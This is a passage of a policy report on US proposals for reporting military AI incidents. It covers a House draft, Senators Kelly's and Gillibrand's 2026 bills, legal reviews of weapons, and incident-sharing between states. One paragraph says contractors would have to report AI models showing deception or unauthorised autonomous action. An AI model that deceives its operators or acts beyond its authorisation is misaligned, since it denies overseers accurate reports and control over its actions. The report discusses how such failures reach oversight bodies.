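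The draft does not make clear whether some publicly known failures would count. Its definition of AI comes from a 2020 law and covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That might include Patriot's rules for classifying aircraft, though the Army could argue that Congress had newer software in mind. If Maven displayed an old classification exactly as designed before the Minab strike, the Pentagon could say that bad data, not the AI, caused the deaths. Maven's failure to flag the old data might still count as a vulnerability, because the draft includes a "systemic issue" in a system or a related component.

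The draft would bar the Pentagon from punishing people, or taking action against their company's contract, solely because they reported a problem in good faith. But unlike the aviation safety system, it does not promise to keep their statements out of court. An operator who reported her own mistake could still be punished if other evidence revealed it, so she would probably be more willing to report a confusing display than an order she had misunderstood.

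Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Pentagon would send the defence committees an unclassified report on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections made. A rise from 100 to 300 reports in a year might mean that the systems had become more dangerous or that people had become more willing to report incidents. To interpret the totals, the committees would need to know how much the military had used the systems and how serious the incidents were.

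The same draft would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover software, such as Maven, that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. Twice a year through 2032, the Pentagon would also have to tell the committees which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

### Two Senate bills

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the only proposal here that would require the Pentagon to publish anything. It would give the Pentagon's test office 18 months to publish standards online for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. The standards would be unclassified as far as practicable.

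Publishing standards carries less risk than publishing results. An enemy who knows that testers must jam a drone's radio does not know whether the drone passed. Outside engineers could still point out a missing test, but voters could not tell whether a weapon met the standards.

Kelly's bill would also bar any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision from entering service unless the test office certified it. The office has never had this power, and its findings on other weapons are advisory. It would have to test such a weapon against jamming and deception, and retest it after significant software updates. That would be a lot of work for an office that lost most of its posts in 2025. Without more staff, it might approve weapons after shallow reviews or delay good ones.

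The bill's incident repository would cover malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a system chose the wrong target but nobody fired. The Pentagon would model it on aviation safety reporting. NASA runs the best-known American system of that kind for civil aviation. It removes names from reports and publishes the reports in a searchable database. Kelly's version would borrow the reporting practices but release nothing to the public. Legislators would get a classified briefing twice a year.

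Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, focuses on companies that supply the Pentagon with the most capable AI models. They would have 72 hours to report thefts, foreign attempts to gain access, compromised supply chains and data tampering. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and previously undisclosed dangerous behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

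These deadlines suit a stolen model better than a weapon that performs badly. A contractor might not think a program that occasionally mistakes a tractor for a tank is alarming enough to report, although the bill also covers other behaviour that poses a significant risk to military operations. The test office is not among the Pentagon offices that must receive each report under the bill. The Pentagon could add it, and would have good reason to, because testers need to know about a fault to look for it in the next trial.

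| Proposal | Record | Who would receive it | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft | Individual incidents and vulnerabilities | A designated Pentagon official | No |
| House draft | Annual totals, trends and corrections | Defence committees | Not automatically |
| Kelly's bill | Test standards | Anyone | Yes, except classified parts |
| Kelly's bill | Trends in incidents | Defence committees, in classified briefings | No |
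| Gillibrand's bill | Companies' incident reports | Pentagon offices; the armed services committees get a notice | No |

Publicity about Minab may have influenced Kelly's bill, which would also create a Pentagon office to reduce civilian harm. But the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had also drawn attention to the directive in early 2026, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

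### The unfinished defence act for 2027

None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026, because Congress had not passed the defence act for 2027. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version eight days earlier, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig.

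On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards passing a larger bill that might include the defence act. He said the text might appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). One unresolved dispute was over ending funding for the war with Iran, so the reporting rules could fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

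The May draft is only a rough guide to what might become law. By July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version also required procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The Senate version set out a much more detailed policy on autonomous weapons but did not directly address the existing waivers. Both chambers' drafts also included provisions on reporting AI incidents. Kelly's requirement to publish test standards could become law only if negotiators added it to the act or Congress passed it separately.

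### Legal reviews in other countries

Many countries have a separate duty to examine weapons before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It does not require a government to publish its conclusion or share it with other governments. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

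Governments that are open about these reviews mostly publish the procedure. Britain's military doctrine centre described its process in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), and Australia explained its own in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. Neither country routinely publishes the review of each weapon. Outsiders can therefore learn which legal questions the lawyers ask, but not how they answered them for a particular weapon.

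Publishing an individual review is possible, at least for a simple weapon. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, published his review of a combat shotgun in *The Army Lawyer* in 1997. A review of an autonomous drone would be more sensitive, because the drone's legality could depend on how reliably it distinguishes soldiers from civilians and in what conditions it fails. A government could still publish the restrictions its lawyers imposed, such as a ban on using the drone in towns, and keep the error rates secret.

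A review can also become outdated. For example, lawyers might approve a drone because it mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher only once in every 1,000 encounters, and later trials might show that in heavy rain it does so once in every 50. The lawyers would need the new results to decide whether to restrict the drone, so they should receive failure reports even if nobody else outside the programme does.

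The United States is trying to speed up some of its weapon reviews. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 says lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services must use each other's test results to speed up approvals, and cannot repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This sharing is sensible because a commander under drone attack may lose people while waiting for approval. But if the first review missed a fault, the other services might miss it too. Sharing reports of later failures as quickly as approvals would reduce that danger.

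### Sharing incidents between states

International commitments on military AI do not yet include a general duty to report failures. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states supported the main American initiative, a political declaration on military AI and autonomy, by November 2024. Under the declaration, governments should guard against failures and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly, but they do not have to tell one another when this happens.

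In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and other dangerous encounters through their naval attachés, and officials met every year to review the agreement. These exchanges could reduce misunderstandings without being made public.

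An agreement of this kind could help if a drone strayed across a border or fired at a foreign ship, because a quick message that the drone had malfunctioned might prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message, and its rival would have trouble checking it without the drone's logs, which neither side would readily hand over.

Rivals are also unlikely to share failures that the other side has not noticed. After a collision at sea, both navies already know that something happened, but reporting a failed test at home could reveal a weakness that the other side might exploit.

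Allies and customers who use the same weapon have better reasons to share information about such failures. British and American investigators exchanged evidence about the 2003 Tornado shootdown, but South Africa said the manufacturer of an anti-aircraft gun had not warned it of the fault that killed nine of its soldiers. Governments could address this without a treaty by using purchase contracts to require manufacturers to warn every owner of a weapon about a dangerous fault found in any unit.
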